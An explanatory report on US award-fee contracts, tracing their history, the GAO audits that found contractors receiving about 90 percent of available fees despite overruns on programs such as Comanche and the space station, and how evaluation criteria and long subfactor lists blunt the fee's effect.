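# Award-fee contracts and the record of fees paid despite poor performance

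## How an award-fee contract works

An award-fee contract lets the customer decide, after each stretch of work, how much profit the contractor has earned. The two sides agree on a maximum at the start. A board of officials then reviews the work, typically every six months, and a senior official decides how much of the maximum to pay. US agencies have used these contracts since the early 1960s, mainly for work whose quality was hard to define numerically in advance, such as weapons development, spacecraft and support services. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* that the median defense contract paid 90 percent of the available fee, even though some of the programs included were years late. A panel that judged an AI lab's safety effort and set the lab's pay accordingly would be running the same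 kind of scheme.

### Why a government repays costs

When an agency buys office chairs, it agrees on a price with the supplier, who bears the loss if the chairs cost more to make than expected. Such fixed prices are the default in *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing.

A fixed price works badly when nobody knows what the job will cost. Suppose an agency wants a satellite with a sensor that no one has built before. A firm that has to name a price can pad it heavily, so that the agency probably overpays, or guess low and run out of money halfway through. For such work the agency may sign a cost-plus contract, which repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. Contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts for the government, may do this only if they cannot define the work well enough for a fixed price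 or cannot estimate its cost accurately enough. The contract includes an estimate of total cost, and the contractor exceeds it without approval at its own risk, but the government bears most of the risk of a wrong estimate.

The fee is the contractor's profit. Reimbursing a company's costs leaves it about where it started, so few firms would take the work without a fee. The fee is also the one part of the payment that the government can withhold, which matters because a contractor whose costs are reimbursed loses little by spending more. GAO describes the theory as the government taking on most of the cost risk but keeping control of most or all of the profit as leverage. Federal law bans setting the fee as a percentage of whatever the contractor spends, a method under which every wasted dollar would raise the profit.

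### Fixed, incentive and award fees

If both sides expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $8 million, a contractor under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract receives $8 million whether the job costs $90 million or $140 million. According to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009), such a contractor has no incentive to control cost apart from the ceiling on what the government will pay.

An incentive fee replaces the constant with a formula. The contract names a target cost, a target fee and a share ratio, which divides each dollar of overrun or saving between the two sides:

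fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

With a share ratio of 80/20, the government pays 80 cents of each extra dollar and the contractor pays 20. If the job costs $110 million, the fee is 8 + 0.20 × (100 − 110), or $6 million. If it costs $90 million, the fee is $10 million. The contract also sets a minimum and a maximum fee, such as $3 million and $13 million. Once costs pass $125 million, the fee stays at its minimum and the government keeps repaying costs.

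The contractor's profit on this job, under four kinds of contract, comes out as follows.

| Actual cost | Firm fixed price of $108 million | Fixed fee | Incentive fee, 80/20 | Award fee, pool of $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $18 million | $8 million | $10 million | $0 to $8 million |
| $100 million | $8 million | $8 million | $8 million | $0 to $8 million |
| $110 million | loss of $2 million | $8 million | $6 million | $0 to $8 million |
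| $140 million | loss of $32 million | $8 million | $3 million | $0 to $8 million |

The last column cannot be calculated from the actual cost. Cost affects an award fee only through the officials' judgment of it, and they also judge whatever other factors they have chosen.

A customer might give up the formula because it requires numbers that the parties must agree on before the work begins. Those are easy enough to set for a missile's range or an engine's thrust, but hard to set for the quality of a contractor's management. Hogenmiller (1992), in *Utilization of Award Fee Contracts at Navy Regional Contracting Centers*, pointed out another weakness of formulas, which is that a firm whose fee depends on beating a target cost gains by negotiating a higher target. He expected award fees to reduce this incentive, since no formula ties them to cost. They are unlikely to eliminate it, because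 the parties also set the award-fee pool as a percentage of estimated cost.

The fullest case for the award fee is Hunt's *Use of the Award Fee in Air Force System and Subsystem Acquisition* (1980). Hunt argued that uncertain work needs government managers who stay involved after the contract is signed, and that deciding the fee afterwards gives them a reason to monitor the work and gives the contractor an incentive to listen to them. He thought the award fee also came closer than most methods to the principle that "profit should be earned, not awarded in advance". Many auditors would dislike his conclusion that the freedom to judge was the whole advantage of the method, and that Air Force offices were wrong to keep trying to make their ratings objective.

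*Subpart 16.4* of the codified FAR, which covers incentive contracts, restricts award fees to work for which it is "neither feasible nor effective" to set objective targets in advance for cost, schedule and technical performance. The agency must also expect the contract to make success more likely by motivating exceptional performance, and expect the benefits to justify the extra work of evaluation. The 2002 Code of Federal Regulations had the same phrase about targets, so that condition applied to the contracts that GAO later audited. The 2026 rewrite requires the work to be "too complex or uncertain" for such targets. The Department of Defense (DoD) *Class Deviation* has required the department's contracting officers to use the new text since March 16, 2026.

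An agency uses an award fee because it has no agreed way to measure performance, so when a board later rates the work at 93 out of 100, neither an auditor nor the contractor has an agreed measurement to check the rating against. GAO distinguishes outcomes that an agency can identify and measure beforehand from those it can identify but not measure, and from those it cannot identify at all. The difficulty is smaller in the second case, because the board can at least compare the work with a described result. In the third, the board has to decide what result it wanted while it is judging whether the contractor achieved it.

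An agency can use more than one kind of fee in the same contract. Of the 93 defense contracts GAO sampled for its 2005 report, 52 had only award fees, 27 had only incentive fees and 14 had both. With both, a formula could determine the fee for cost performance while a board judged the rest. An agency can also add an award fee to a fixed-price contract, on top of the normal profit already included in the price. This is uncommon. Cost-plus contracts made up 94 percent of the contracts with award fees in fiscal year 2008.

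### Where the form came from

According to Nevel's *Cost Analysis of Cost Plus Award Fee Contracts* (1997), the Navy issued the first award-fee contract in July 1962, for logistic support on the Pacific island of Kwajalein, and NASA followed in 1963 with one for research and development on a nuclear-powered rocket engine. Both NASA and the Defense Department had relied heavily on fixed fees, and Congress was complaining about overruns and excess profits. Formula incentives were the popular remedy, but they suited development and production better than services, which NASA was buying on a very large scale. In 1963, the committee that wrote the armed services' purchasing rules allowed award-fee contracts as an experiment.

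The award fee was originally a fixed fee that could be adjusted upward. Unlike earlier fees, the adjustment was decided by the government alone, and the contractor could not challenge the decision under the disputes clause, the standard contract term for settling disagreements. Nevel considered this the method's most distinctive feature and argued that agencies had good reason to want a payment they controlled because legislators at the time were angry about giveaways.

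The economist Frederic Scherer made the early theoretical case for award fees in a 1964 book on weapons buying. As Hogenmiller recounts, Scherer proposed that a central "Performance Evaluation Board" of six to ten knowledgeable people should assess contractors after the fact, and that good work should bring higher profit or more sales. He wanted to apply this to research and development, where uncertainty made formulas unworkable, although agencies were then using award fees mostly for support services. Agencies later extended award fees to development work, and NASA still called its boards Performance Evaluation Boards when GAO examined the agency in 2007. Most of the boards that agencies set up, however, belonged to the offices buying the work rather than to a central body as Scherer had proposed.

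### How officials decide a fee

Each contract has an award-fee plan, which sets out the criteria officials will use to judge the contractor, the weight of each criterion, the scale that links ratings to money, and the division of the fee pool among evaluation periods. When a period ends, the fee decision goes through eight steps, which GAO compiled from Air Force, Army and Navy guides.

1. Officials who have followed the work report on the contractor's performance. Most plans name particular people as performance monitors for particular areas.
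2. Program officials compile the data and prepare a briefing or summary for the evaluation board.
3. The board meets. The contractor may submit an assessment of its own performance and brief the board in person.
4. The board considers all of this and recommends a rating.
5. The fee-determining official, usually someone outside the program, makes an initial decision and notifies the contracting officer.
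6. The contracting officer tells the contractor, which may appeal to the fee-determining official.
7. The fee-determining official makes the final decision. In the period that GAO studied, this included whether to move any unearned fee into a later period, a practice that agencies call rollover.
8. The contracting officer issues the decision and modifies the contract to authorize payment.

NASA's award-fee contracts work in much the same way. According to GAO's *NASA Procurement* (2007), monitors track the contractor's work during the evaluation period and report to a board. The contractor also assesses its own work, often in writing, and an official sets the fee after reading the board's findings.

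The contractor can make its case before the board rates the work and again after the initial decision. The second chance is weaker than an ordinary appeal because it goes to the official who made that decision. *Subpart 16.4* describes both the decision and the method for reaching it as unilateral and "solely at the discretion of the Government". Evaluation also takes a good deal of labor. In each evaluation period, monitors keep records throughout, staff write briefings and board members meet. This burden is why the FAR requires benefits to be weighed against administrative cost.

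The board's members come from the customer's side. They may include engineers, logistics and quality specialists, program managers, contracting staff, lawyers, financial managers, and people from the organizations that will use the product. If the contract has subcontracting goals, the local small business office may also be represented. GAO found that board members on major weapons programs generally come from the program office, which runs the acquisition day to day. The fee-determining official is more senior, such as a program executive officer for a weapon system or a garrison commander for services at a base.

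The people with formal authority over the fee may not be the ones who really decide it. Hunt studied 15 Air Force award-fee contracts and found that the government's program manager, who was often not a member of the board, normally chose and supervised the monitors. The program manager's briefings and recommendations usually determined what the board and the official did. Fifteen contracts from one service in the late 1970s cannot show that this happens everywhere, but the eight steps would tend to produce it, since a board that meets twice a year depends on the information program staff give it.

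Award-fee plans allow officials to change the criteria, and the weight given to each, from one evaluation period to the next. A program office might reward design work in the first year and give more weight to testing in the third. A formula lacks this flexibility. However, the contractor does not know at signing what will earn the later fees, and outsiders may be unable to compare scores from two periods because the criteria may have changed.

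### The money at stake

Award-fee pools are small compared with the cost of the work. GAO estimated from its sample that about three-quarters of defense award-fee contracts had pools worth between 7 and 15 percent of contract value, and most of the rest had smaller ones. The most common figure was 7 percent, on 23 percent of contracts, followed by 10 and 15 percent. One contract, for a troubled missile-warning satellite system called Space-Based Infrared System High, offered 20 percent, which GAO regarded as outside the norm. On the ten large NASA contracts in GAO's 2007 review, the pool ranged from 1.5 percent, for the nonprofit university that operates the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to 11 percent, for the International Space Station.

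Some contractors also receive a base fee, a fixed sum that does not depend on the quality of the work. Defense rules capped it at 3 percent of contract value, though the program office for the F/A-22 fighter obtained an exception and paid 4 percent. GAO estimated that about 60 percent of cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee (46 to 73 percent, allowing for the margin of error). On those contracts, the award fee was often the contractor's only possible profit. In such cases, board members would know that a poor rating reduced the company's entire profit, not just a bonus on top of it.

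A round-number example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose an agency signs a contract with an estimated cost of $1 billion, no base fee and a fee pool of 10 percent, or $100 million. The work will take five years. The award-fee plan divides the pool equally among ten six-month periods, so $10 million is available in each. (Agencies can also divide it unequally, and Air Force policy in Hunt's day favored holding back larger shares for later periods.)

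In the first period the plan gives half the weight to technical performance and a quarter each to schedule and cost control. The board scores the contractor at 96 on technical performance, 92 on schedule and 88 on cost control:

0.50 × 96 + 0.25 × 92 + 0.25 × 88 = 93

On the simplest scale, each point is worth 1 percent of the period's pool. If the pool is $10 million, a contractor that scores 93 earns $9.3 million, and the other $700,000 is unearned fee.

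Suppose the agency is worried about cost and changes the plan for the second period, so that cost control carries half the weight and technical performance a quarter. If the contractor performs exactly as before, its score falls to 91 and its fee to $9.1 million. The change doubles the weight on cost control but lowers the fee by only $200,000, in a period when the contractor spends about $100 million. Weights matter little when all the scores are high and close together. For the new weights to affect the fee much, the board would have to score cost control far below the other criteria.

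In the same example, the contractor's fee depends heavily on the board's willingness to give lower scores. Ten points are worth $1 million, which is a tenth of the period's possible profit but only about 1 percent of its costs. Suppose the work ends up costing $1.5 billion and the board keeps scoring it at 93. The contractor collects $93 million in fees over the ten periods, the same as it would have with no overrun, while the government repays an extra $500 million in costs. Under an incentive fee with a $100 million target and an 80/20 share ratio, that overrun would have automatically eliminated the fee or reduced it to whatever minimum the contract guaranteed.

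### How much agencies use it

According to GAO, federal agencies spent over $300 billion, or 14 percent of all procurement dollars, on contracts that included award fees in fiscal years 2004 through 2008. That sum includes contractors' reimbursed costs, and the fees were a small part of it. NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security accounted for more than 95 percent of the spending in 2008.

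Award-fee contracts had become much more common since their experimental years. Nevel put their average share of defense spending after 1968 at between 1 and 3 percent. In fiscal years 1999 to 2003, they took 13 percent of the Defense Department's contract dollars but made up only 3.4 percent of its contract actions, because agencies reserved them for big jobs. NASA used them far more. GAO reported that they accounted for 48 percent of NASA's contract dollars in fiscal years 2002 to 2004, and in 2008 about 85 percent of the money NASA committed to cost-plus contracts went to contracts with award fees.

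## How much of the fee was paid, and on which programs

GAO published three audits of award fees between 2005 and 2009, the first on the Defense Department, the second on NASA and the third on five agencies. Contractors usually received about 90 percent of the fee they could have earned. The auditors chose contracts differently each time, and only the defense audit used a random sample, so only its results can be generalized to contracts outside its sample.

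### Defense contracts, 2005

GAO sampled from 597 defense contracts with award or incentive fees that were active in fiscal years 1999 through 2003 and had at least one contract action worth $10 million or more. It selected all 12 contracts on which actions of that size totaled more than $2 billion, and drew another 81 at random from the rest. The Department of Defense had committed $51.6 billion to these 93 contracts over the five years, almost a third of its total for award-fee and incentive-fee contracts.

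The list came from a federal purchasing database, and GAO's auditors checked 30 of its entries against other records. Ten had a wrong or missing contract type. Only three of those errors would have wrongly added a contract to the list or left one off, so GAO judged the data reliable enough to use.

Of the 93 contracts, 66 offered an award fee, and the offices running them could produce complete payment records for 63. The records covered 572 evaluation periods, some on contracts signed as early as fiscal year 1991.

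The median contract had paid 90 percent of the available fee, with a range of 36 to 100 percent. Just over half of the contracts in GAO's chart, 33 of 63, had paid between 83 and 96 percent. The median for individual fee decisions was higher, at 93 percent.

| Share of the period's fee that the contractor received | Evaluation periods | Percent of the 572 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 to 100 percent | 320 | 56 |
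| 81 to 90 percent | 134 | 23 |
| 71 to 80 percent | 62 | 11 |
| 61 to 70 percent | 23 | 4 |
| 31 to 60 percent | 20 | 3 |
| 1 to 30 percent | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing | 9 | 2 |

These are raw counts from the sample. GAO weighted them to represent all the department's award-fee contracts and estimated that contractors received 70 percent or less of the available fee in only 9 percent of periods, and no fee in 1 percent.

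GAO estimated that award-fee payments totaled $8 billion from the start of each contract until it collected its data. The margin of error for dollar totals was up to 25 percent, so the true sum could have been anywhere from $6 billion to $10 billion. For most percentages, the margin was up to 10 percentage points. Even at the low end of that margin, the median contract would have paid 80 percent of the fee.

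GAO's treatment of rolled-over fee raises its figures for whole contracts. When a program office had rolled over unearned fee, GAO excluded that money from the amount available while the contractor could still earn it. The results therefore show a contractor that had missed part of its fee, but could still recover it, as having missed none.

### NASA's ten largest contracts, 2007

GAO's NASA review covered the ten award-fee contracts to which NASA committed the most money in fiscal years 2002 through 2004. They had an estimated value of more than $31 billion and accounted for 44 percent of the money NASA committed to cost-plus-award-fee contracts in those years. GAO chose the contracts for their size, so the results cannot be used to make estimates about smaller ones, and the review has no margins of error.

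NASA paid between 80 and 99 percent of the maximum fee on these contracts. The average was 90 percent, and the payments totaled almost $1 billion.

Seven of the ten were service contracts. NASA paid 80 percent of the fee on two of them, both with Lockheed Martin, and 89, 90, 90, 90 and 91 percent on the other five. Those five covered running the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, base operations at Kennedy Space Center and Cape Canaveral, information systems managed from Alabama, mechanical engineering at Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, and life-sciences support at Ames Research Center in California. The five contractors did unrelated work for different NASA centers, yet their percentages were within two points of each other. Averaging over several years tends to bring such figures closer together, but such a narrow range still makes it hard to believe that they mainly measured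 differences in performance.

NASA officials said they were satisfied with the services, but GAO had little evidence to check this against because it could not compare the service contracts with targets for cost, schedule and results. The other three contracts were for end items, NASA's term for products such as satellites, so GAO could compare the finished product with what NASA had originally ordered. All three ran late and cost more than planned. NASA paid 92, 97 and 99 percent of the fee on them, a higher share than on any of the service contracts.

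### Energy, Health and Homeland Security, 2009

The 2009 audit added the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, which GAO's earlier award-fee reports had not covered. For these departments, GAO collected data on all 47 contracts that had an award fee and more than $50 million committed to them in fiscal years 2004 through 2008. The results therefore have no sampling error, but they leave out smaller contracts.

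| Department | Evaluation periods | Fee available | Fee paid | Share of dollars paid | Median share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 115 | $978 million | $830 million | 85% | 91% |
| Health and Human Services | 41 | $23 million | $20 million | 87% | 95% |
| Homeland Security | 54 | $74 million | $58 million | 78% | 83% |

In each department the share of dollars paid is lower than the median, so the median alone makes the departments look a little more generous than they were. This can happen when a few periods go badly or when the larger pools earn lower scores, and the published totals are not detailed enough to tell which. Energy withheld $148 million of the $978 million available.

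Homeland Security had the lowest median, 83 percent. GAO took this to mean that the department typically rated its contractors lower than the other agencies did. Its contractors may have done worse work, or its boards may have been stricter, but the audit had no separate measure of the work to show which.

The same report updated the figures for the Defense Department and NASA. It covered 645 periods on 100 contracts, including 435 periods at those two agencies, and the contractor received no fee in only six of the 645. Three NASA contracts left over from the earlier review again had a median of 90 percent of the fee paid. The Defense Department had by then calculated its own median for 2007, which was 93 percent.

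### Fees on troubled programs

A high average payment is reasonable if the work was good. The audits became notorious because of a few programs on which the customer clearly did not get what it planned to buy, at the planned price and time. GAO calls these results acquisition outcomes. The four defense programs it singled out were the Army's Comanche reconnaissance helicopter, the F/A-22 and Joint Strike Fighter aircraft, and the missile-warning satellites of Space-Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High). In its NASA review, GAO added the International Space Station, a computer system that processes data from Earth-observation satellites, and Landsat-7, a satellite that photographs the Earth's surface.

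| Program | Cost growth | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
| SBIRS High | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | more than 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |
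| Space station | $5.6 billion to $13 billion (131%) | 8 years | $425.3 million | 92% |
| Earth-observation data system | $766 million to $1.2 billion (over 50%) | more than 2 years | $103.2 million | 97% |
| Landsat-7 | $342.7 million to $409.6 million (20%) | 9 months | more than $17 million | 99% |

The cost figures for the four defense programs cover research and development across the whole program, while the NASA figures each cover a single contract. The Joint Strike Fighter's 100 percent reflects unearned fee that its contractor could still win later. Landsat-7's 99 percent includes a separate incentive fee that NASA paid over six years for the satellite's performance in orbit.

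The main contractors on four of the Defense Department's most troubled programs together received $1.7 billion in award fees. Dividing each payment by its percentage gives a total of about $1.9 billion available, so these contractors received about 91 percent of it. The median for defense contracts was 90 percent. The Army cancelled one of the four programs, Comanche, in 2004, before it had produced a usable weapon.

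The F/A-22 program changed its baseline, its official cost and schedule targets, 14 times. These changes may explain part of the gap between the fees and the outcomes. A board that compared six months of work with the newest targets could reasonably find a contractor on track, even if an auditor using an earlier baseline would find it more than two years late.

### Did the outcome affect the fee?

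According to the title of the 2005 report, the Defense Department paid billions in fees "regardless of acquisition outcomes". The following April, David Walker, the head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee that the department's acquisition, business and contract management practices would together continue to waste billions of dollars unless it corrected them.

"Regardless" could mean that contractors collected high fees even on programs that went badly. The table is enough to show that. It could also mean that the outcome made no difference to the fee, which is much harder to show because it requires knowing what contractors earned on programs that went well. GAO gave the fees for the failures it named and the distribution of fees for all 63 contracts, but it did not publish a comparison of fees on successful and failed contracts.

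The fees paid on the seven programs suggest that officials did not ignore cost overruns completely. On the three NASA contracts, the share paid falls as cost growth rises, from 99 percent for Landsat-7 to 97 for the data system and 92 for the space station. Among the defense programs, the Joint Strike Fighter had the least cost growth in percentage terms and the highest share paid, and the program with the most cost growth had the lowest share. Of the two in the middle, Comanche and the F/A-22, the one with more cost growth was paid the higher share. Seven programs picked because they were in trouble cannot establish a trend, and the Joint Strike Fighter's ranking depends on how GAO treated fee that remained open.

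Defense Department data show a similar pattern. The department's review of 2007 payments included measures of cost and schedule efficiency for 137 contract actions, which accounted for 67 percent of the award fees paid. Cost efficiency is usually the planned cost of the completed work divided by its actual cost, and schedule efficiency is usually that same planned cost divided by the planned cost of the work scheduled. According to GAO, defense officials noted that contractors earned lower fees when either measure fell below 90 percent. GAO did not report how much lower, and the department cautioned that the measures did not account for the circumstances behind a contractor's performance.

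Even when contractors lost award fee, the amounts were small compared with the cost growth. The SBIRS High contractor earned the lowest share of the seven, missing about $56 million in award fee while the program's development costs rose by $3.7 billion. It lost about a cent and a half in fee for each extra dollar of cost. These figures leave out the contract's separate incentive fees for cost and mission success. The space station's contractor missed about $37 million on a contract whose cost grew by more than $7 billion.

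"Regardless" was too strong if it meant that outcomes had no influence on the fees. "With little regard to" would have fit the evidence better.

### Who caused the overruns

The audits are weakest on whether the contractors were at fault, which matters because a small penalty would be fair if a contractor had done little wrong. In the NASA report, GAO said that it had not tried to determine who was responsible for the poor results and that it would "make no conclusion as to whether the fee paid was appropriate". Citing the space station as a case of a contractor rewarded for failure therefore goes further than GAO did.

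Costs on the station rose for several reasons. NASA enlarged the scope of the contract. The loss of the shuttle Columbia, other problems with the shuttle program, and actions by partner countries delayed assembly. The contractor, Boeing, also overran its costs and expected another $76 million in overruns before the contract ended. GAO did not say how much of the $7 billion came from each cause, so nobody can work out what the fee should have been.

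The Air Force signed the original Landsat-7 contract. NASA then took it over, removed the satellite's main instrument from the contractor's job, and set a new baseline, from which the 20 percent growth is measured. The satellite did work well enough in orbit to earn the incentive fee included in its 99 percent.

GAO itself gave reasons to doubt that cost growth on Defense Department programs measures a contractor's performance. It had long complained that weapon programs started with unrealistic estimates, unstable requirements and technology that was not ready. An overrun is the difference between the estimate and the actual cost, so a program whose estimate is 30 percent too low will overrun however well the contractor works. Contractors bear some of the responsibility, since GAO blamed low estimates and inflated promises on competition for contracts and funding. But a board scoring a contractor's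 work from January to June is probably right not to deduct points for a bad estimate made five years earlier.

The audits also had no comparison group of similar programs without award fees, so GAO could not tell whether the fees improved results. The F/A-22, for example, might have cost even more with a fixed fee. The closest comparison in the 2005 sample was 27 contracts that had only incentive fees. Contractors overran the target price, or expected to, on 52 percent of them. The comparison is poor because work that suits a formula should probably be easier to price, but it does show that overruns were common without award fees. By 2009, officials at the five agencies still could not tell GAO how much of a good result came from the fee and how much from other motives, such as a contractor's wish to protect its reputation.

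In *Award Fees and Their Relationship to Contract Success* (2015), Sherman and Lipscomb, two officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, made the related complaint that GAO had judged contractors by the outcomes of whole weapon systems, which depend on many factors, and had not closely analyzed the award-fee plans. The first criticism is fair, but the second is overstated, since GAO's auditors read the plans and the boards' reports for the contracts in their sample and described a number of them.

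Sherman and Lipscomb then ran their own test on contracts from a Navy command. They classed six contracts as successes and one as a failure. Among the successes, higher fees went with higher scores in the government's separate system of contractor performance ratings, but the sample was far too small for the result to be statistically significant. A larger sample would not have helped much, because the customer produces both the fee and the rating, and a match between them could reflect only the officials' favorable opinion of the contractor.

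### The case for the officials who set the fees

The most direct reply to the 2005 audit was *Why Didn't the DoD Defend Their FDO's Listed in GAO Report 06-66?* (Gill, 2011). Gill, a member of the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center, which bought the service's satellites, defended the fee-determining officials (FDOs). In his view, the report implied that they were not doing their jobs properly, and the department's leaders let the implication stand. He relied on his own experience and on conversations with program managers, including several whose programs GAO had examined, and offered no new data.

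Gill thought that GAO's auditors judged programs by cost and schedule, while program managers cared most about whether the system would work when soldiers and pilots needed it. Managers regarded some overruns and delays as normal in work at the edge of what is technically possible. His example was GPS. Its early development ran late and over budget, and people doubted that it could be built or would be useful. Once it worked, people forgot about the overruns. Gill reported that many of his colleagues expected the same to happen with the programs GAO had criticized.

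GPS is a convenient example because it became one of the most useful things the Air Force ever bought. Comanche also ran late and over budget, but it never entered service, so its later usefulness cannot excuse the overruns. Managers could not know in advance which kind of program they had. If a system's value becomes clear only after it is in use, that is a reason to hold back much of the fee until then rather than pay 85 or 91 percent along the way.

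Gill's point about blame is stronger. He listed unsteady funding, growing requirements and technical difficulty as common causes of trouble, and said the government itself caused much of the cost growth and delay. Outsiders saw only the total cost growth and delay, while people close to a program could see which failures were the contractor's. GAO's account of how weapon programs go wrong largely supports him. But a judgment that only insiders can make is hard to check, and the insiders included the program office, which would itself have been to blame for many of the problems.

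Gill also objected to GAO's recommendation that agencies pay award fees only for work that is better than satisfactory. He thought it made sense where the fee was a bonus on top of an ordinary profit. But where the award fee was the entire profit, he argued that a contractor that meets its requirements has a right to a fee. In his view, expecting it to do more than the contract required to earn any fee would encourage gold-plating, meaning expensive extras that the agency did not order.

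The department's written response, dated December 12, 2005, and reproduced by GAO, accepted three of the seven recommendations and partly accepted the other four. It defended paying some award fee for satisfactory work as "fair and reasonable", though it agreed that contractors should have to perform excellently to earn most of the money. GAO answered that agencies could use a base fee to pay for acceptable work. That was possible, but many cost-plus-award-fee contracts had no base fee, and applying GAO's recommendation to those contracts without adding one would have left a contractor with no profit for doing what it had agreed to do. The department never adopted the recommendation, and GAO eventually closed it as not implemented.

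In its letter, the department did not dispute the payout figures or argue that the contractors on the four named programs had earned their fees. Gill believed that senior leaders had found it more expedient to cut back on award-fee contracts than to defend the officials who had run them. But the leaders may simply have agreed with GAO. Before the audit came out, senior officials, including the department's head of acquisition, had complained that contractors were routinely earning high fees on programs with overruns and delays.

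### How little the scores differed

If Gill was right that none of the overruns was the contractors' fault, the boards' scores were fair, but an outsider could still learn very little from them. Someone who saw only the percentages would guess that Comanche went better than two NASA service contracts. Comanche's contractor received 85 percent of its fee, though the helicopter never entered service. NASA paid 80 percent on the service contracts, and its officials said they were satisfied with the results.

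More than half of the 63 defense contracts fell within a 13-point band. Within that band, the boards had to express every difference they saw between ordinary and very good work, and also allow for changes in criteria, bad luck and the habits of particular officials. Differences within the band therefore probably contain little information about performance.

Nearly all these contractors may have performed very well, each on its own part of a badly planned program. GAO's audits cannot rule this out, because they contain no independent measure of the contractor's share of the work. The high scores therefore do not prove either lax grading or good performance, since they can be checked only against the opinions of the people who gave them.

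The contractor developing the Missile Defense Agency's Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon for shooting down missiles, had received 95 percent of the available fee despite a series of cost increases and delays. In 2002 the agency made the fee depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and, GAO reported, received none of the $73.6 million available.

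## What evaluation boards were asked to score

GAO found only two contracts in its 2005 sample that tied award fee directly to a program's results, one of them the Airborne Laser contract. Defense programs more often scored contractors on things like how responsive their managers were to officials, how good their proposals were and whether they delivered required data on time. A board could judge all of these fairly and still learn little about whether the program was going well.

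### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

NASA's 2001 award-fee guide, as summarized by GAO, divided evaluation factors into three kinds. Input factors concern the procedures a contractor uses, such as testing methods, quality assurance, purchasing and budget controls. Output factors count or record activity. Outcome factors compare the results of the work with its purpose.

The staffing and scheduling examples below come from contracts that GAO audited, and the others are invented for comparison.

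| Kind of factor | Call center | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Enough staff on duty for the expected number of calls | Quality of the contractor's scheduling system |
| Output | Number of calls answered | Number of planned tests completed |
| Outcome | Callers get correct answers | The satellite returns usable images |

NASA told its centers to consider outcome factors first. It regarded them as the best sign of success and the cheapest to administer, since output factors require counting. It accepted output factors for routine work if the count was logically connected to the program's goals. It was warier of input factors, which it thought could distract contractors from the result and might have little or no value on service contracts.

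A contractor can score well on inputs and outputs even when the program fails. Suppose a satellite contractor stays on schedule, answers every query within a day and completes all 200 planned tests, but none of the tests covers the part that later breaks in orbit. A board that scores schedule, responsiveness and testing might accurately give the contractor a 95. In 2009, NASA officials similarly told GAO that a satellite contractor's performance becomes meaningless without a successful launch.

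Scoring inputs is still defensible. On a ten-year development program, a board that meets every six months usually has to judge the contractor before the result exists. The contractor also has much more control over its own procedures than over the result. GAO found that quarterly evaluations had worked on three Pentagon renovation contracts, where officials could easily assess short-term progress, but it doubted that quarterly or even semiannual evaluations would reveal much about a long development effort. Boards on long development programs probably scored the contractor's conduct because they could observe it.

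### Responsiveness, paperwork and staffing

On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management. The criterion covered how responsive the contractor was to its government customers, how accurate its contract proposals were, and whether it delivered required data on time. These things matter to program office staff, who have to deal with the replies and documents, but their weight meant they could offset mediocre work elsewhere. If each point is worth 1 percent of the pool, a contractor with 100 for management and 60 for everything else would score 80 overall and collect about $45 million of the $56 million available.

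NASA's Landsat-7 satellite contract had similar items. According to GAO, the board considered the responsiveness of the contractor's corporate management, the quality of its scheduling system, and whether it removed staff promptly when tasks ended. The board was also supposed to consider the weekly scheduling of teleconferences about the schedule. The plan listed 9 subfactors for technical performance, 12 for program management, and 17 for business management and cost. Another nine criteria, including resourcefulness and communication, brought the total to 47.

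A Department of Health and Human Services contract for a call center had 19 performance categories. Some concerned results, such as response times, but GAO objected to others that measured effort. One of these required the contractor to match staffing to the forecast number of calls. A fully staffed call center can still give callers wrong answers, and a contractor that handled the same calls with fewer people might lose points.

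GAO chose these examples to illustrate a problem, and it did not count how many criteria in its samples measured inputs. All ten contracts in its NASA review had at least some outcome criteria. The examples therefore show that fees depended on many other criteria besides outcomes, but not how much of the fee usually depended on outcomes.

### Dividing a pool among 100 subfactors

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's award-fee plan had the longest list of criteria in the audits. Its three broad factors covered programs, science and engineering; management of the institution; and public outreach. GAO counted 96 subfactors under them in fiscal year 2004 and 108 in 2005. The list probably grew because the laboratory had about 500 active task orders. NASA told GAO that it had cut the number of subfactors to 57 for 2006 and planned 45 for 2007. On a life-sciences contract at Ames Research Center, evaluators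 considered as many as 50 subtasks for a single task order.

NASA had warned centers in its guide against spreading the fee over many factors, because doing so weakens the emphasis on each factor, makes it easier to overlook any one item, and adds paperwork.

Take the $10 million period from the earlier example and divide it equally among 100 subfactors. Each is worth $100,000. A contractor that scores 93 on all of them earns $9.3 million. Now suppose that it fails completely on one subfactor, the reliability of the flight software, and scores zero there:

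(99 × 93 + 0) / 100 = 92.07

The fee falls to $9,207,000, so the contractor loses $93,000 in a period when it spends about $100 million on the work. Repairing the software could easily be more trouble for its managers than that money is worth, and if the fee were their only concern, they would leave the problem alone. With four equally weighted factors, the same failure would lower the score to 69.75 and cost the contractor $2,325,000, which is 25 times as much.

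Long lists of subfactors also tend to bring overall scores closer together. If a contractor's scores on individual subfactors vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the average of 100 has a standard deviation of 1 point. Real scores are not independent, because a well-run company usually does many things well, so the effect is weaker. It could still help explain why the payouts in the audits were so close together, though not why they were so high.

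The equal weights are a simplification, because a board could lower the score for a whole factor after one serious failure. NASA's rules also contain an explicit exception to averaging. *Award fee evaluation factors*, a section of the agency's purchasing regulations, requires plans that consider safety or security to let officials rate the contractor unsatisfactory overall after a major breach, whatever its other scores. Officials can choose whether to use this power. A major breach of safety includes an accident that kills someone, causes the mission to fail or does at least $1 million of damage. NASA (2025) kept this provision when it revised its regulations in December 2025.

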